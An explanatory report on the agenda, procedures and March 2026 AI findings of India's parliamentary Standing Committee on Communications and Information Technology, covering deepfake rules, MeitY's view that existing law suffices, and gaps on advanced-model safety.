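# India's parliamentary IT committee and its 2026-27 review of AI safety and deepfakes

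## What did the committee announce in October 2026?

On 28 October 2026, an official bulletin listed 17 subjects that India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology will examine during its 2026-27 term. They include social media regulation, artificial intelligence (AI) safety, cybersecurity, the semiconductor industry and deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that pass for a real record of a person or event. The committee examines the work of three ministries, including the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for AI, online platforms and computer chips.

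The committee questions officials and companies and then issues reports. It does not write laws, and the government may decline its recommendations. The October bulletin came before the questioning and reports, so it lists topics and contains no findings. The committee was already familiar with much of the subject matter. Before drawing up the list, it had reported on AI and on fake news, and MeitY had told it about amendments to the rules on AI-made content.

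### The subjects

The fullest press account is Rediff's *India's IT Committee To Review AI Safety, Deepfakes, Cybersecurity, Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026), an edited version of a report by the news agency PTI. Its summary names eight areas, which fall into four groups:

- Online platforms: the regulation of social media.
- AI: the regulation of synthetically generated information, and AI safety controls, ethical standards and guardrails for AI development.
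- Security: cybersecurity.
- Hardware and infrastructure: the semiconductor ecosystem, cloud and data centre infrastructure, high-performance and quantum computing, and the management of electronic waste.

This list is partial. It gives eight areas for 17 subjects, and a broad area such as social media may cover several entries in the bulletin.

Rediff refers to "regulation on deepfakes" in its opening sentence and to the regulation of synthetically generated information (SGI) in its summary. SGI is the Indian legal term for content that someone has artificially made or altered so that it appears authentic. It is probably closer to the committee's own wording, and "deepfakes" is probably the journalist's paraphrase. The difference matters a little because an inquiry into SGI starts from a category MeitY already uses in its rule-making, while "deepfake" is an everyday word with a less precise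 meaning.

The phrases about AI itself are less precise. "Safety controls" could mean tests that developers run before releasing a model, duties on companies that use the model, or both. "Guardrails" is even vaguer, since people use it for technical limits inside a system and for legal limits on its maker. The committee therefore has much room to decide how far this part of its inquiry goes.

As background to the social media part of the list, Rediff cites widely reported incidents of age-inappropriate content, the circulation of child sexual abuse material and alleged censorship. The first two are complaints that platforms leave too much online, while the third is that someone is taking too much down, so a committee that takes all three seriously will have to ask who decides on removals as well as how fast they happen. Rediff also mentions a "critical" advisory on AI agents that CERT-In,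 the national cybersecurity agency, issued in mid-October.

### The legal terms behind the list

The platform subjects depend on a few terms from Indian law. An *intermediary* is a service that stores or passes on other people's content, such as a social media platform. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they meet certain duties. This protection is called *safe harbour*. In its summary *Review of mechanism to curb fake news*, PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi research group that follows Parliament, also describes safe harbour as an exemption for intermediaries. The duties are in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules of 2021, or *IT Rules*.

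Suppose a user uploads a fabricated video in which a candidate appears to withdraw from an election. Safe harbour will normally protect the platform because it did not make the video. But if the platform has neglected one of its duties under the IT Rules, it can lose that protection and may have to answer in court for the video. The government can therefore put pressure on platforms by rewriting those duties, without asking Parliament for a new Act.

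According to Storyboard18's *MeitY to present AI impact report to parliamentary committee on March 5*, MeitY issued advisories in November 2023 and March 2024 that urged social media companies to comply with the IT Rules and act more strongly against AI-generated deepfakes. The advisories relied on general duties in the rules, and the ministry later drafted amendments specific to synthetic content. The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026) reports that these include a definition of synthetically generated information (SGI), compulsory labels, and metadata that identifies a file as synthetic.

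### Members, ministries and chair

Voters directly elect the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's Parliament, while state legislatures choose most members of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house. A *departmentally related standing committee* has members from both houses and covers the same group of ministries from year to year, unlike a committee that Parliament creates for a single bill. Webindia123's *Parliamentary Standing Committees reconstituted* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, gives the number of newly appointed chairs as 24, one for each committee. Every committee has 31 seats, 21 for the Lok Sabha and 10 for the Rajya Sabha, though several began the term with vacancies.

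The committee's other two ministries are Information and Broadcasting, and Communications, which has separate departments for posts and telecommunications. The committee therefore has to divide its time between AI and subjects as varied as the post office, quantum computing, the state broadcaster, cable television and mobile networks.

Committee members serve one-year terms. Prokerala's *Department-related Parliamentary Standing Committees reconstituted for 2026-27* (2026) gives 26 September 2026 as the start of the present term, and the two previous committees also began on 26 September. Webindia123 reports that Nishikant Dubey of the Bharatiya Janata Party, which leads the national government, remains chair. He already headed the committee in October 2024, so this is at least his third term as chair. Opposition members can also chair committees. Shashi Tharoor of the Congress party, for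 example, heads the External Affairs committee.

The members are politicians and not necessarily technology specialists. The 27th report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, on AI, lists the film composer Ilaiyaraaja and the screenwriter V. Vijayendra Prasad among the Rajya Sabha members for 2024-25. It also lists the members for 2025-26, because the inquiry ran across both terms. An inquiry can therefore continue after the term in which it began, so a subject that is unfinished in September 2027 need not be dropped.

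Besides investigating subjects it chooses, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology must consider each ministry's annual request for money and report on it. Its *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* cites Rule 331E of the Lok Sabha's rules of procedure as the source of this duty. In February 2025, the committee heard officials from four ministries and departments over two days as part of this work, according to PRS Legislative Research's log of sittings. It considered four draft budget reports the following month.

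### What is new and what has come back

The committee chooses its subjects every autumn. The Lok Sabha's *Bulletin-Part II* (2023) lists all 34 subjects for 2023-24, of which 13 concerned information and broadcasting, 10 MeitY, 8 telecommunications and 3 the postal service. Udayavani's *Parliamentary panel on IT to examine mechanism to curb fake news* (2024), another PTI report, gives a shorter account of the 2024-25 selection. The table compares the three years. A dash for 2023-24 means that the subject had no entry of its own, while a dash for either of the other years means only that the press summary does not name the subject.

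| Area | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Emergence of AI and related issues | Impact of the emergence of AI | Safety controls, ethical standards, guardrails |
| Deepfakes | – | – | Regulation of SGI |
| Social media and news | Misuse of platforms, women's security online, monopolistic practices | Mechanism to curb fake news | Regulation of social media |
| Cybersecurity | Review of the cybersecurity scenario | Regulation and monitoring of digital and cyber crime | Cybersecurity |
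| Electronics and chips | Domestic manufacture of electronics and IT hardware | – | Semiconductor ecosystem |
| Data centres, cloud, advanced computing | – | – | Cloud and data centres; high-performance and quantum computing |
| Electronic waste | – | – | Management of e-waste |
| Streaming platforms | Emergence of streaming platforms | Emergence of streaming platforms | – |
| Cryptocurrency | – | New forms of currency and their impact | – |

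The committee had already chosen to look at the "emergence" of AI in 2023 and 2024, a heading broad enough to cover jobs, investment and almost anything else. The 2026 wording is about control. Some of the difference may come from Rediff's paraphrase, so single words are weak evidence of a new focus. A narrower question would still make sense, since the inquiry that began in 2024 has already produced the 27th report and the committee has little reason to repeat a general survey.

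The committee has also returned to social media regulation. SFLC.in (2026), a legal group that works on digital rights, submitted questions for a committee sitting scheduled for 3 August 2026. The agenda was "Social and Digital platforms and their regulation", and MeitY and the major platforms were due to brief the members. In the previous term, the committee also examined net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike. Asianet Newsable's *Panel to call Meta, Google, X over net neutrality, equal access* (2026) reports that Dubey announced in May that the committee would call the large technology companies on that subject.

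Data centres, advanced computing, e-waste and the regulation of SGI were not on the complete list from 2023. Some of them may have been added in 2025-26, so they are not necessarily new this year. The committee was already concerned about deepfakes, and its 2024 inquiry into fake news had led it to discuss labels for AI-generated content, but synthetic content is now a separate item on the list.

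Rediff gives 17 as the total for the whole committee, exactly half the 2023 figure. However, the eight areas in its summary all appear to fall under MeitY, and none is obviously from broadcasting, posts or telecommunications. The remaining entries may cover those fields, or 17 may be the count for MeitY alone, in which case the committee has taken on considerably more than 17.

Other committees published their selections around the same week. IANS's *Parliamentary panel on Finance selects 46 subjects* (2026) reported on 24 October that the Finance committee would study the prospects and emerging issues of AI in the financial sector. Its 46 subjects also include virtual digital assets, the official Indian term that covers cryptocurrency, so a parliamentary committee still has that topic even if the IT committee has dropped it. Jagran Josh's *National Exams 2026* (2026) describes a similar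 list, on examination integrity and coaching centres, from the panel that covers education. The committees divide subjects by ministry rather than by technology, so no single committee covers all of AI. A bank's use of AI to judge loan applications, for instance, belongs more naturally to the Finance committee.

Past lists also show that selecting a subject does not always start an inquiry. Between the September 2023 bulletin and the spring 2024 general election, PRS Legislative Research logged briefings on three of the 34 subjects: digital payments, cable television and the government's network of village service centres. AI was on that list but had no sitting of its own. The committee selected it again in October 2024 and heard MeitY's briefing on 9 January 2025. The committee generally moved faster that term, holding hearings on fake news, streaming platforms, AI and media law by the end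 of January.

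## How does a listed subject become a report, and must the government obey it?

The government does not have to obey the committee. Under Rule 331N of the Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Rules of Procedure and Conduct of Business in Lok Sabha* (2024), a standing committee's report has "persuasive value" and counts as considered advice. In January 2026, when the AI inquiry was nearly over, the committee's chair, Nishikant Dubey, said, "We will present suggestions to the Government. They will then make a decision" (Asianet Newsable, *Parliamentary Panel to Table AI Report in Budget Session*).

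The rules set out most of the steps between the list and that advice. The Speaker, who presides over the Lok Sabha, adds detail through standing instructions, collected in the Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Directions by the Speaker* (2019).

### Choosing a subject and asking for papers

The committee's annual choice of subjects starts with a memorandum, which members considered on 7 October in 2024. Rule 331E gives a standing committee four functions: examining budget requests, bills, ministries' annual reports and long-term policy documents. The rule does not mention inquiries the committee chooses itself, but an annual report covers so much of a ministry's work that almost any subject could come under that function.

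The same rule bars the committee from considering a ministry's day-to-day administration. The committee could therefore ask whether MeitY's system for removing deepfakes works, but probably could not supervise the removal of one video. If the government brought an AI bill to Parliament, the committee could examine it only if the Speaker or the chairman of the Rajya Sabha referred it. Drafting laws is not one of the committee's functions.

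Much of the questioning happens in writing. Under Direction 59, the committee may require a ministry to send a memorandum of its views before officials appear. Members read the memorandum first, and their questions at the hearing are supposed to clarify it or pursue new points that arise. The finished reports reproduce many of the ministry's answers at length.

### Hearings

A ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant, normally represents it at a hearing, though the chair may accept another senior officer. The committee may also hear outside experts and interested parties, on its own initiative or at their request. Others can suggest questions, as SFLC.in did before the August 2026 sitting on social media.

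The committee can send for "persons, papers and records" under Rule 270 and examine witnesses on oath under Rule 272. But if someone disputes whether evidence is relevant, the Speaker decides, and the government may refuse to hand over a document if it considers that disclosure would harm "the safety or interest of the State". That ground for refusal could matter for cybersecurity, where a ministry can plausibly make that argument about many of its most useful papers. The committee also needs the Speaker's approval before it calls a state government official.

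Committees meet in private under Rule 266. Staff keep a verbatim record, but nobody may publish the evidence until the committee has laid it before the House. Members may not tell the press about the proceedings or the draft conclusions before the report comes out. Chairs do discuss ongoing inquiries in general terms, as Dubey did with reporters in January 2026.

### From draft to Parliament

The Lok Sabha's staff write the draft report, and the chair approves it before it goes to the members. The chair then reads it out paragraph by paragraph and asks the committee to accept each one. Rule 331I requires reports to be based on "broad consensus", and a member who disagrees may attach a note of dissent.

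After the committee adopts the report, the chair presents it to the Lok Sabha without debate, and a member lays it before the Rajya Sabha. If Parliament is not sitting, the chair can give the report to the Speaker, who may order its publication straight away.

### The government's reply

The rules on standing committees, 331C to 331N, set no deadline for the government's reply. The working standard appears to be three months. The Hindu reported in 2020 that Speaker Om Birla had asked for a list of recommendations that the government had not accepted, or on which action had been pending for more than three months. Direction 73A does require each minister to tell the House every six months how far the ministry has carried out the recommendations of the Lok Sabha's departmental committees.

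The committee then publishes an *action-taken report*, which reproduces the replies and judges them. The Standing Committee on Finance (2026) used four categories in a report of this kind:

- recommendations that the government accepted
- recommendations that the committee dropped after reading the reply
- recommendations on which the committee rejected the reply
- recommendations that still awaited a final reply

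If the committee rejects the government's reply, the government faces further correspondence but no penalty. The committee comments on the reply, the government answers the comments, and the chair lays a final statement of what the government did. Lok Sabha's *Statements of Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology-Laid* records that Dubey laid one during the 2025-26 term for a report on the postal department's 2024-25 budget, well after that financial year had ended.

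The whole exchange can take more than a year. The committee considered a draft report on India's preparedness for 5G on 3 February 2021 and the action-taken report on 28 March 2022, almost 14 months later, according to the sittings log kept by PRS Legislative Research. Budget reports move faster. The committee considered its report on MeitY's 2025-26 budget on 18 March 2025, and Parliament Digital Library's *Parliamentary Committee Reports* dates the action-taken report to 19 August, five months later. The fake news cycle took more than 20 months, from the committee's hearing of broadcasters and editors in November 2024 to The Week's coverage of the action-taken report in August 2026.

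### The AI inquiry, with dates

The introduction to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the dates of the committee's AI inquiry and lists the witnesses at each hearing.

| Date | Step | Who appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2025 | Evidence | MeitY |
| 5 March 2025 | Evidence | MeitY, renewable energy, financial services, revenue |
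| 26 June 2025 | Evidence | MeitY, home affairs, defence and its research organisation, power |
| 5 January 2026 | Evidence | MeitY, telecommunications, tourism, culture, legal affairs, agriculture, sports |
| 27 January 2026 | Evidence | MeitY, civil aviation, corporate affairs, personnel, tax and investigation agencies |
| 27 March 2026 | Adoption | Committee members |
| 30 March 2026 | Presentation to both houses | – |

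The inquiry took 445 days (nearly 15 months) from the first hearing to the report's presentation, or 539 days (almost 18 months) from the selection of subjects in October 2024. The hearings took up most of that time, including a gap of more than six months between June 2025 and January 2026. The committee adopted the report two months after the last hearing and presented it three days later.

The committee's term ended during that gap. Under Rule 285, a committee that runs out of time may report this to the House, and its successor receives the evidence and any preliminary report. The successor then decides whether to take up the subject again. The 2025-26 committee selected AI again and used the three hearings from the previous year. The handover was easy because 28 of the 31 members stayed on. A general election would normally change far more of the membership, but the new committee can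 still follow up its predecessor's work. In December 2024, for example, the committee considered an action-taken report on a postal inquiry that its predecessor had completed before that year's election.

### What that pace means for 17 subjects

An inquiry that took as long as the one on AI could not finish within the present term. To present a report by 25 September 2027, the committee would have needed to hold its first hearing in early July 2026, before it had chosen its subjects. If the inquiry took 539 days from the October 2026 bulletin, the report would come out in April 2028. The action-taken report might then follow between September 2028 and June 2029, judging by the intervals for the MeitY budget and 5G reports. The next general election is due by about June 2029.

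The AI inquiry may have been unusually slow because it covered the use of AI across much of the government. A narrower inquiry, such as one into labels for synthetic content, could need only two or three hearings, and the committee already has material on that subject. But other technology inquiries have taken longer. The committee heard evidence on citizens' data security in July 2021 and considered the draft report in July 2023. It held hearings on cybersecurity in March 2021 and April 2022, and the subject was still on its list in September 2023.

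The committee also has too few meetings for all its subjects. Five hearings on each of 17 subjects would make 85, but the committee held only its 20th sitting of the 2024-25 term on 26 June 2025, nine months into the year. Several of those sittings dealt with budgets, which take priority because Rule 331G sets a fixed period for the reports and does not let the committee ask for more time, while an inquiry it has chosen for itself can wait. The committee is still busy by Parliament's standards. The Wire counts about 1,700 meetings of 27 financial and departmental committees during the 2019-2024 Lok Sabha, or roughly 13 a year each, averaging two hours.

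The list is therefore best read as a set of subjects the committee can choose from. At the same rate, the Finance committee would need 230 hearings to cover the 46 subjects IANS reported, more than anyone could realistically expect it to hold.

### How many subjects and recommendations succeed?

Neither PRS nor Parliament appears to publish the share of listed subjects that reach a report. Report numbers are a poor substitute because they also count budget and action-taken reports. The AI report was the committee's 27th since the 2024 election, but at least 12 of those 27 were of these two kinds. The committee considered one action-taken report and four budget reports in December 2024, then four more budget reports in March 2025. These seem to be its first nine reports, since the one on MeitY's 2025-26 budget was the ninth, and none was an inquiry into a chosen subject. Lok Sabha's *Presentation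 of 16th to 20th Reports of the Standing Committee* shows that the 16th and 17th were again replies on budgets.

Lokmat Times reports that the departmental committees together presented 73 reports in the 2026 Budget Session, about three per committee. That total has the same problem, because the committees have to report on their ministries' budgets in that session.

According to *Maha*, a June 2025 report by the news agency UNI, Birla said governments had implemented 97% of the Estimates Committee's more than 1,000 reports over 75 years. This is the figure most likely to mislead readers about how governments treat recommendations. The Estimates Committee is a separate body that looks for savings and better administration in public spending, so its record is weak evidence of how MeitY would respond to a proposal for new duties on AI companies. As UNI gives it, the figure also counts whole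 reports rather than individual recommendations.

There seems to be no equivalent rate for the IT committee, though anyone could calculate one from the chapters of its action-taken reports. In the Finance committee's example, the chapter of accepted recommendations takes up 60 pages and the other three chapters take up one page each, so the government probably accepted nearly everything. But a ministry can easily accept a vague recommendation, such as one to "strengthen coordination", and carry on much as before.

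### Do such committees matter?

PRS Legislative Research's *Parliament committees are not political instruments* gives three reasons for having them: closer scrutiny of an increasingly technical government, a way for experts and the public to contribute, and a forum that works all year. The full Parliament's recent record makes the first reason more persuasive. *Functioning of Parliament during Monsoon Session 2026* (Menon, 2026) reports that the Lok Sabha worked for 15% of its scheduled time between 20 July and 13 August. Question Hour, when ministers answer members in person, ran for nine minutes all session, and ministers answered two of 380 listed questions aloud. The house passed nine of 11 bills with only the minister speaking. By comparison, a two-hour committee hearing with a ministry's top official is substantial scrutiny.

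It also leaves a record that outsiders can later use to hold MeitY to its answers. The AI report reproduces the ministry's written answers and attaches the minutes of the sittings. The answers include an itemised budget for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year AI programme.

When government and opposition members agree on a recommendation, it is harder to dismiss as partisan, but the need for consensus may also discourage criticism. After the January 2026 hearing, Dubey said that members of all parties had thanked MeitY for a step it had already taken, writing to the platform X about obscene images made with its chatbot, Grok.

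The most obvious objection is that the committee's reports are not binding, though this is partly because its purpose is to advise. It can still change policy if the ministry has not made up its mind and the advice arrives in time. Delay is therefore the more damaging weakness, and private hearings make it worse, because the public had to wait more than 14 months to read what MeitY told the committee in January 2025. When the report came out in March 2026, some of its material was out of date, including a forecast of what AI would add to India's economy "by 2025". Birla has acknowledged, at least indirectly, that replies are slow. NDTV's *Governments Should Take House Panels' Reports In Constructive Manner* (2025) reports that he urged officials to submit action-taken reports promptly.

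All the witnesses named in the introduction to the AI report came from ministries or government agencies, with none from AI companies, independent research or civil society groups. An inquiry into AI safety that heard only officials would have little to check their answers against. The committee could fix this weakness without changing the rules, because Rule 331L already allows it to seek expert and public opinion.

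## What did the committee conclude about AI in March 2026?

The committee concluded that India lacks the computing power, skills and data to use AI widely. In the last paragraph of its recommendations, it also urged the government to "explore the possibility of a comprehensive legislation" against the misuse of AI. MeitY had told the inquiry that existing law was adequate.

The 27th report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology is about 260 pages long. Part I, the first 200 pages, reproduces the ministries' written answers. Part II has 29 numbered paragraphs of observations and recommendations. Most of these paragraphs repeat the ministries' answers, then give the committee's own view in the last sentence or two.

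The committee usually states its view mildly. In 24 of the 29 paragraphs, it expresses a hope or asks a ministry to keep it "apprised". It uses the word "urge" in only three paragraphs, on the deepfake rules (paragraph 7), using AI against illegal immigration (paragraph 24), and education and legislation (paragraph 29).

### Computing, skills and data

In paragraph 6 of Part II, the committee names three "fundamental barriers" to using AI at scale: computing, grassroots skills and datasets. It writes that it found these during its examination, but the wording comes almost unchanged from a MeitY answer in paragraph 32 of Part I. The diagnosis may well be right, but it is the ministry's own account of its problems and remedies, which the committee accepted.

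Both consider data the most serious barrier. Useful government data sits in separate departments, and MeitY said that foreign developers had often trained their models on English-language material that represents India's languages and cultures poorly. The ministry's main remedy is AIKosh, a public repository of datasets and AI models. According to paragraph 39 of Part I, AIKosh held 10,016 datasets, which users had downloaded 29,757 times, an average of about three downloads each. This is low for a national repository and suggests that much of the data is not what developers need. The committee's own paragraph on the subject gives the number of datasets but not the number of downloads.

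The committee's most concrete recommendations are on skills. MeitY cited a forecast by the consultancy Bain that India would have 2.3 million AI jobs by 2027 but only about 1.2 million people able to fill them. The committee wants AI scholarships from the lower school grades, fellowships and doctoral research in every university, and data centres and AI labs throughout the country. The government had already planned 570 labs and launched 27.

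The government had arranged access to 38,231 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, at under ₹65 an hour. MeitY put the global price at more than ₹200. Just over 270 users had registered.

### The risks the committee recorded

The Ministry of Home Affairs gave the fullest account of AI-assisted crime (Part II, paragraph 18). It described criminals using AI to clone voices and fabricate videos for fraud, write phishing emails, build fake banking apps and release malware that adapts with little human effort. It was especially concerned about AI-generated child abuse material and fake sexual images used for blackmail.

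The Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, explained how some of the financial crimes work. A bot can try stolen card numbers with different expiry dates and security codes across many online shops. Other bots can split a large sum into thousands of small transfers in several jurisdictions, making the pattern harder for banks to notice. AI can also produce the invoices and contracts that make a shell company look like a real business, and a deepfake can help a false customer pass a bank's identity check.

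The Department of Financial Services raised different problems, which arise even when nobody acts dishonestly. Financial firms increasingly depend on a few outside suppliers, may be unable to explain a model's decisions, and may all use similar models. If ten banks buy the same credit model and it underestimates the risk of a certain kind of loan, all ten will lend too much at the same time, and a mistake that one bank could have absorbed becomes a threat to the financial system. The committee lists these concerns in paragraph 15 of Part II, but ends the paragraph by hoping that AI tools will become user-friendly and help prevent financial and tax fraud. It recommends nothing on opaque models or dependence on suppliers.

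The committee's position on surveillance is harder to establish. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* lists AI-based surveillance among the risks the committee observed. In Part II of the committee's report, the phrase appears in the Home Ministry's description of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the ministry presented as a protection against unlawful profiling and surveillance. One paragraph earlier, the ministry described its interest in predictive policing, behavioural analysis and facial recognition. The committee praised the ministry's "formidable AI enabled steps" but did not ask how often the systems identify the wrong person.

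The press gave this material more weight. ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* reported that, without AI laws in place, the government was developing such weapons and a national police database that scores individuals on their predicted behaviour. The Ministry of Defence was fairly candid with the committee about the weapons. It said that countries had not agreed on a definition of autonomy and that AI techniques were "not amenable for verified decision making", so unintended outcomes were likely. The committee asked the ministry for a "way-out" of these challenges (paragraph 25), but did not ask whether a person must approve each attack.

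### What it recommended

The table lists the main requests on regulation and safety. The last column shows the situation when the committee adopted the report on 27 March 2026, as far as the ministries' answers show.

| Part II paragraph | Request | Position at adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Speed up the draft IT Rules on synthetic content | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| 8 | Say whether the AI governance report is final | MeitY had released the guidelines on 5 November 2025 |
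| 18 | Pass the Digital India Act soon (a hope) | The government was still drafting it |
| 21 | Open a centre against abusive images soon (a hope) | Proposed |
| 25 | Explain how to handle the challenges of autonomous weapons | No agreed definition of autonomy |
| 29 | Explore a comprehensive law against AI misuse | MeitY considered existing law adequate |
| 29 | Explore age restrictions for certain platforms | No scheme described |

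The committee's request on the IT Rules was already out of date, because the amended rules had taken effect five weeks earlier, as MeitY stated in paragraph 42 of Part I. The staff who drafted the report seem to have combined answers from different months without reconciling them. For example, paragraph 4 of Part II puts the number of datasets on AIKosh at more than 1,000, and paragraph 6 puts it at more than 10,000. The final sitting lasted 30 minutes and ten of the 30 members attended, so members had little chance to notice. PRS Legislative Research repeats the request in its summary, so anyone who reads only the summary would think the amendments were still pending.

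The committee's proposal on age restrictions names no age, no platforms and no way to check how old a user is. An age limit could keep young children away from an unsuitable chatbot. It would do much less to protect a girl whose face an adult puts into a sexual image, because this can happen even if she never uses the platform.

The proposal for a law is also short. The committee justifies it by saying that several other countries already have "stringent and binding laws" against AI misuse, but in that paragraph it does not name them or say which of their provisions India should copy. It gives financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes as examples of misuse, and says women and children most need protection. The word "comprehensive" suggests a law that covers more than these examples, but the committee does not say whether it should bind the developers of AI systems, the businesses that deploy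 them, or only the people who misuse them.

### MeitY's case that existing law is enough

MeitY argues that the law should punish a harmful act whatever tool the offender used. In paragraph 41 of Part I, it describes the IT Act as "technology-neutral", meaning that the Act does not distinguish AI from other computer systems, or AI-made content from human-made content. For example, identity theft is an offence under section 66C whether the thief typed the false messages or a chatbot wrote them. The ministry counted 18 sections of the Act that deal with cyber offences.

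MeitY made the same argument about AI in general. Asked whether India had a central AI law, it replied that risks such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation were "adequately covered under existing legal frameworks" (Part I, paragraph 24), citing the IT Act, the criminal code of 2023 and the Copyright Act of 1957.

There are good reasons for this. A law that defines offences by technology can quickly become obsolete, and a second offence for the same act gives lawyers more to dispute. MeitY can also respond to new problems by amending the IT Rules, as it did in February 2026.

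The argument is weaker on prevention. The committee also asked whether anyone regularly audits AI models for accuracy, and MeitY did not name a body that does. It pointed instead to projects developing audit tools, the national auditor's framework for AI in the public sector, and a consultation paper from the securities regulator. In paragraph 31, it acknowledged that the data protection law creates no audit or certification scheme specific to AI. The law does impose general duties on anyone who processes personal data, but these will not apply fully until about May 2027 because MeitY gave organisations 18 months from November 2025 to comply.

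The government also gave the committee inconsistent answers. MeitY defended existing law, while the Home Ministry said a Digital India Act was "currently under formulation" to replace the IT Act and deal with emerging AI issues. The Home Ministry's answer may date from mid-2025, when its officials appeared before the committee. The committee printed both positions but did not recommend that the ministries reconcile them. The government's view of AI legislation has since changed.

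### Two harms as a test

The committee raised a hard case in paragraph 36 of Part I. People share a harmful image through WhatsApp, AirDrop and other services, and by the time one platform deletes it, copies have spread across India and abroad. For example, if a man uses an AI app to put a colleague's face into a sexual video and posts it, other people may still have copies after the platform deletes his post.

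MeitY's position seems sound at first. Section 67A of the IT Act covers sexually explicit material in electronic form, so the man has probably committed an offence however he made the video. Since February 2026, platforms have had to remove such content within two hours of a complaint, instead of 24, or risk losing their safe harbour. A procedure that MeitY issued in October 2025 also requires large platforms to search for copies by matching hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that lets a platform recognise a known video when someone uploads it again. If the app is an online service, the amended rules also require its operator to take reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful synthetic content.

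Once the video leaves the platforms and is shared over AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby devices, the woman has no host to complain to. If the man ran a downloaded model on his own computer, no online service could have refused him. The shared collection of hashes was not ready either, since the Home Ministry described SURAKSHINI, the centre that would build it, as a proposal.

A comprehensive AI law would not change how AirDrop works or build the collection of hashes. It could place duties on developers who publish image models, though Indian authorities would struggle to enforce them against a foreign group that gives its software away. MeitY has the better argument on this harm. The woman would probably gain more from quick removal and a working hash collection than from another criminal offence.

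The Agriculture Ministry describes a second harm in paragraph 27 of Part II, where it lists reasons why farmers hesitate to use AI. If a system gives bad advice, such as the wrong dose of fertiliser, "it is unclear who is liable" for the lost crop. The cyber offences and removal duties that MeitY described do not help here, because nobody has impersonated anyone, published anything obscene or stolen data. The farmer could try a claim under general consumer or contract law, but would have to show that the advice caused the loss. That is difficult when the system's recommendations are, as the ministry puts it, like a "black box".

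So one ministry reported the kind of legal uncertainty that MeitY said existing law had dealt with. The committee was right to doubt MeitY's assurance, but its own proposal might not cover the farmer's case either. It asked for a law against *misuse*, and a farmer who follows a system's advice is using it as the developer intended. Liability for ordinary errors would need separate provisions, which the committee did not request.

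### Who gave evidence

The minutes at the back of the report list a few witnesses besides the officials named in its introduction. On 9 January 2025, the committee heard two representatives of NASSCOM, India's software industry association, and two policy staff from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The head of Bhashini, the government's language-technology programme, also appeared and was listed with them under experts and stakeholders.

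These four people from industry account for about 5% of the 81 witness appearances in the minutes of the five hearings. All the other witnesses were officials or worked for Bhashini, a government programme. The lists include no independent AI researchers, civil society groups or representatives of deepfake victims. The industry witnesses were not entirely detached from MeitY's programmes either, since NASSCOM runs a training scheme with the ministry and AWS sells the kind of computing that the IndiaAI Mission subsidises. The minutes record that the industry witnesses answered members' questions, but not what they said.

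The hearings were also crowded. They took about 14 hours in total, including time for other business, or roughly ten minutes for each appearance. On 27 January 2026, the committee heard 24 officials in three and a quarter hours. The committee also received written replies to questions that ministries could not answer on the day, but the same officials wrote them.

The official evidence contains contradictions that an outside witness might have challenged. The Enforcement Directorate stated in writing that it was "not using any AI tools" for money laundering investigations (Part I, paragraph 60), but the minutes of its hearing record that it used AI to investigate cases faster and find hidden connections. MeitY said that AI was not causing any job losses, although another of its answers cited an estimate by the consultancy EY that AI would fully automate 24% of tasks. The committee did not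 settle either point in Part II.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the government was doing with AI, or said it was doing, between early 2025 and early 2026. It is much weaker evidence of whether the AI systems involved work, whom they harm and whether existing law protects people in practice.

### What is missing on advanced models

None of the 29 paragraphs in Part II makes a recommendation specifically about the most capable AI models. The committee does not ask for tests before release, reports of serious incidents, access for outside examiners or limits on what AI agents may do without approval. It comes closest in paragraph 3, where it wants MeitY to encourage "stringent monitoring, transparency and accountability" in AI governance generally. In paragraph 13, it notes the launch of a national AI safety institute and asks only for details of MeitY's work on governance.

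In his opening remarks in January 2025, Dubey, the chair, had raised the graver dangers of automated warfare, sophisticated cyberattacks, the creation of bioweapons and irreversible changes to the human genome. Bioweapons and changes to the genome do not reappear in Part II.

A year later, at the hearing of 27 January 2026, his emphasis had changed. He said that the economic value of AI lay in putting it to use in businesses, and that smaller models, with 50 million to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), could handle nearly 95% of uses. This is a sensible way to think about India's spending but a poor guide to the risks, because people in India also use large foreign models, and the government is funding Indian ones with as many as 120 billion parameters. The committee had asked MeitY whether India should restrict foreign systems such as ChatGPT,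 Grok and DeepSeek. MeitY preferred to keep them available with safeguards for personal data.

Part II mentions one agreement on advanced AI, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies made at India's AI summit in February 2026. The committee hoped the summit's results would be implemented "in letter and spirit". But the commitments are voluntary, and they cover only statistics on how people use AI and tests of how well models work in different languages and settings. They don't require companies to check whether their models can help someone attack a power grid.

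The ministries' replies to the report were due around the end of June 2026, by the usual three-month standard. Most of the paragraphs are easy to answer because the committee asked only to be kept informed, so a ministry can send an update. MeitY can answer paragraph 7 by giving the date the rules took effect. Paragraph 29 is the most demanding, but the committee asked the government only to explore a law, so a reply that the matter is under consideration would technically satisfy it.

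## What does India already have in place for AI safety?

India has non-binding guidelines for AI, a small research programme called the IndiaAI Safety Institute, and binding rules for a few uses of AI, such as synthetic media and securities trading. It does not appear to have a general rule requiring developers to test an advanced model before release or report dangerous behaviour afterwards. There is no public sign that the institute has tested a leading model.

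### Two meanings of "AI safety"

"AI safety" can mean protecting people from harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes or biased hiring tools. It can also mean making sure that capable AI systems reliably do what their operators intend and stop when a person tells them to.

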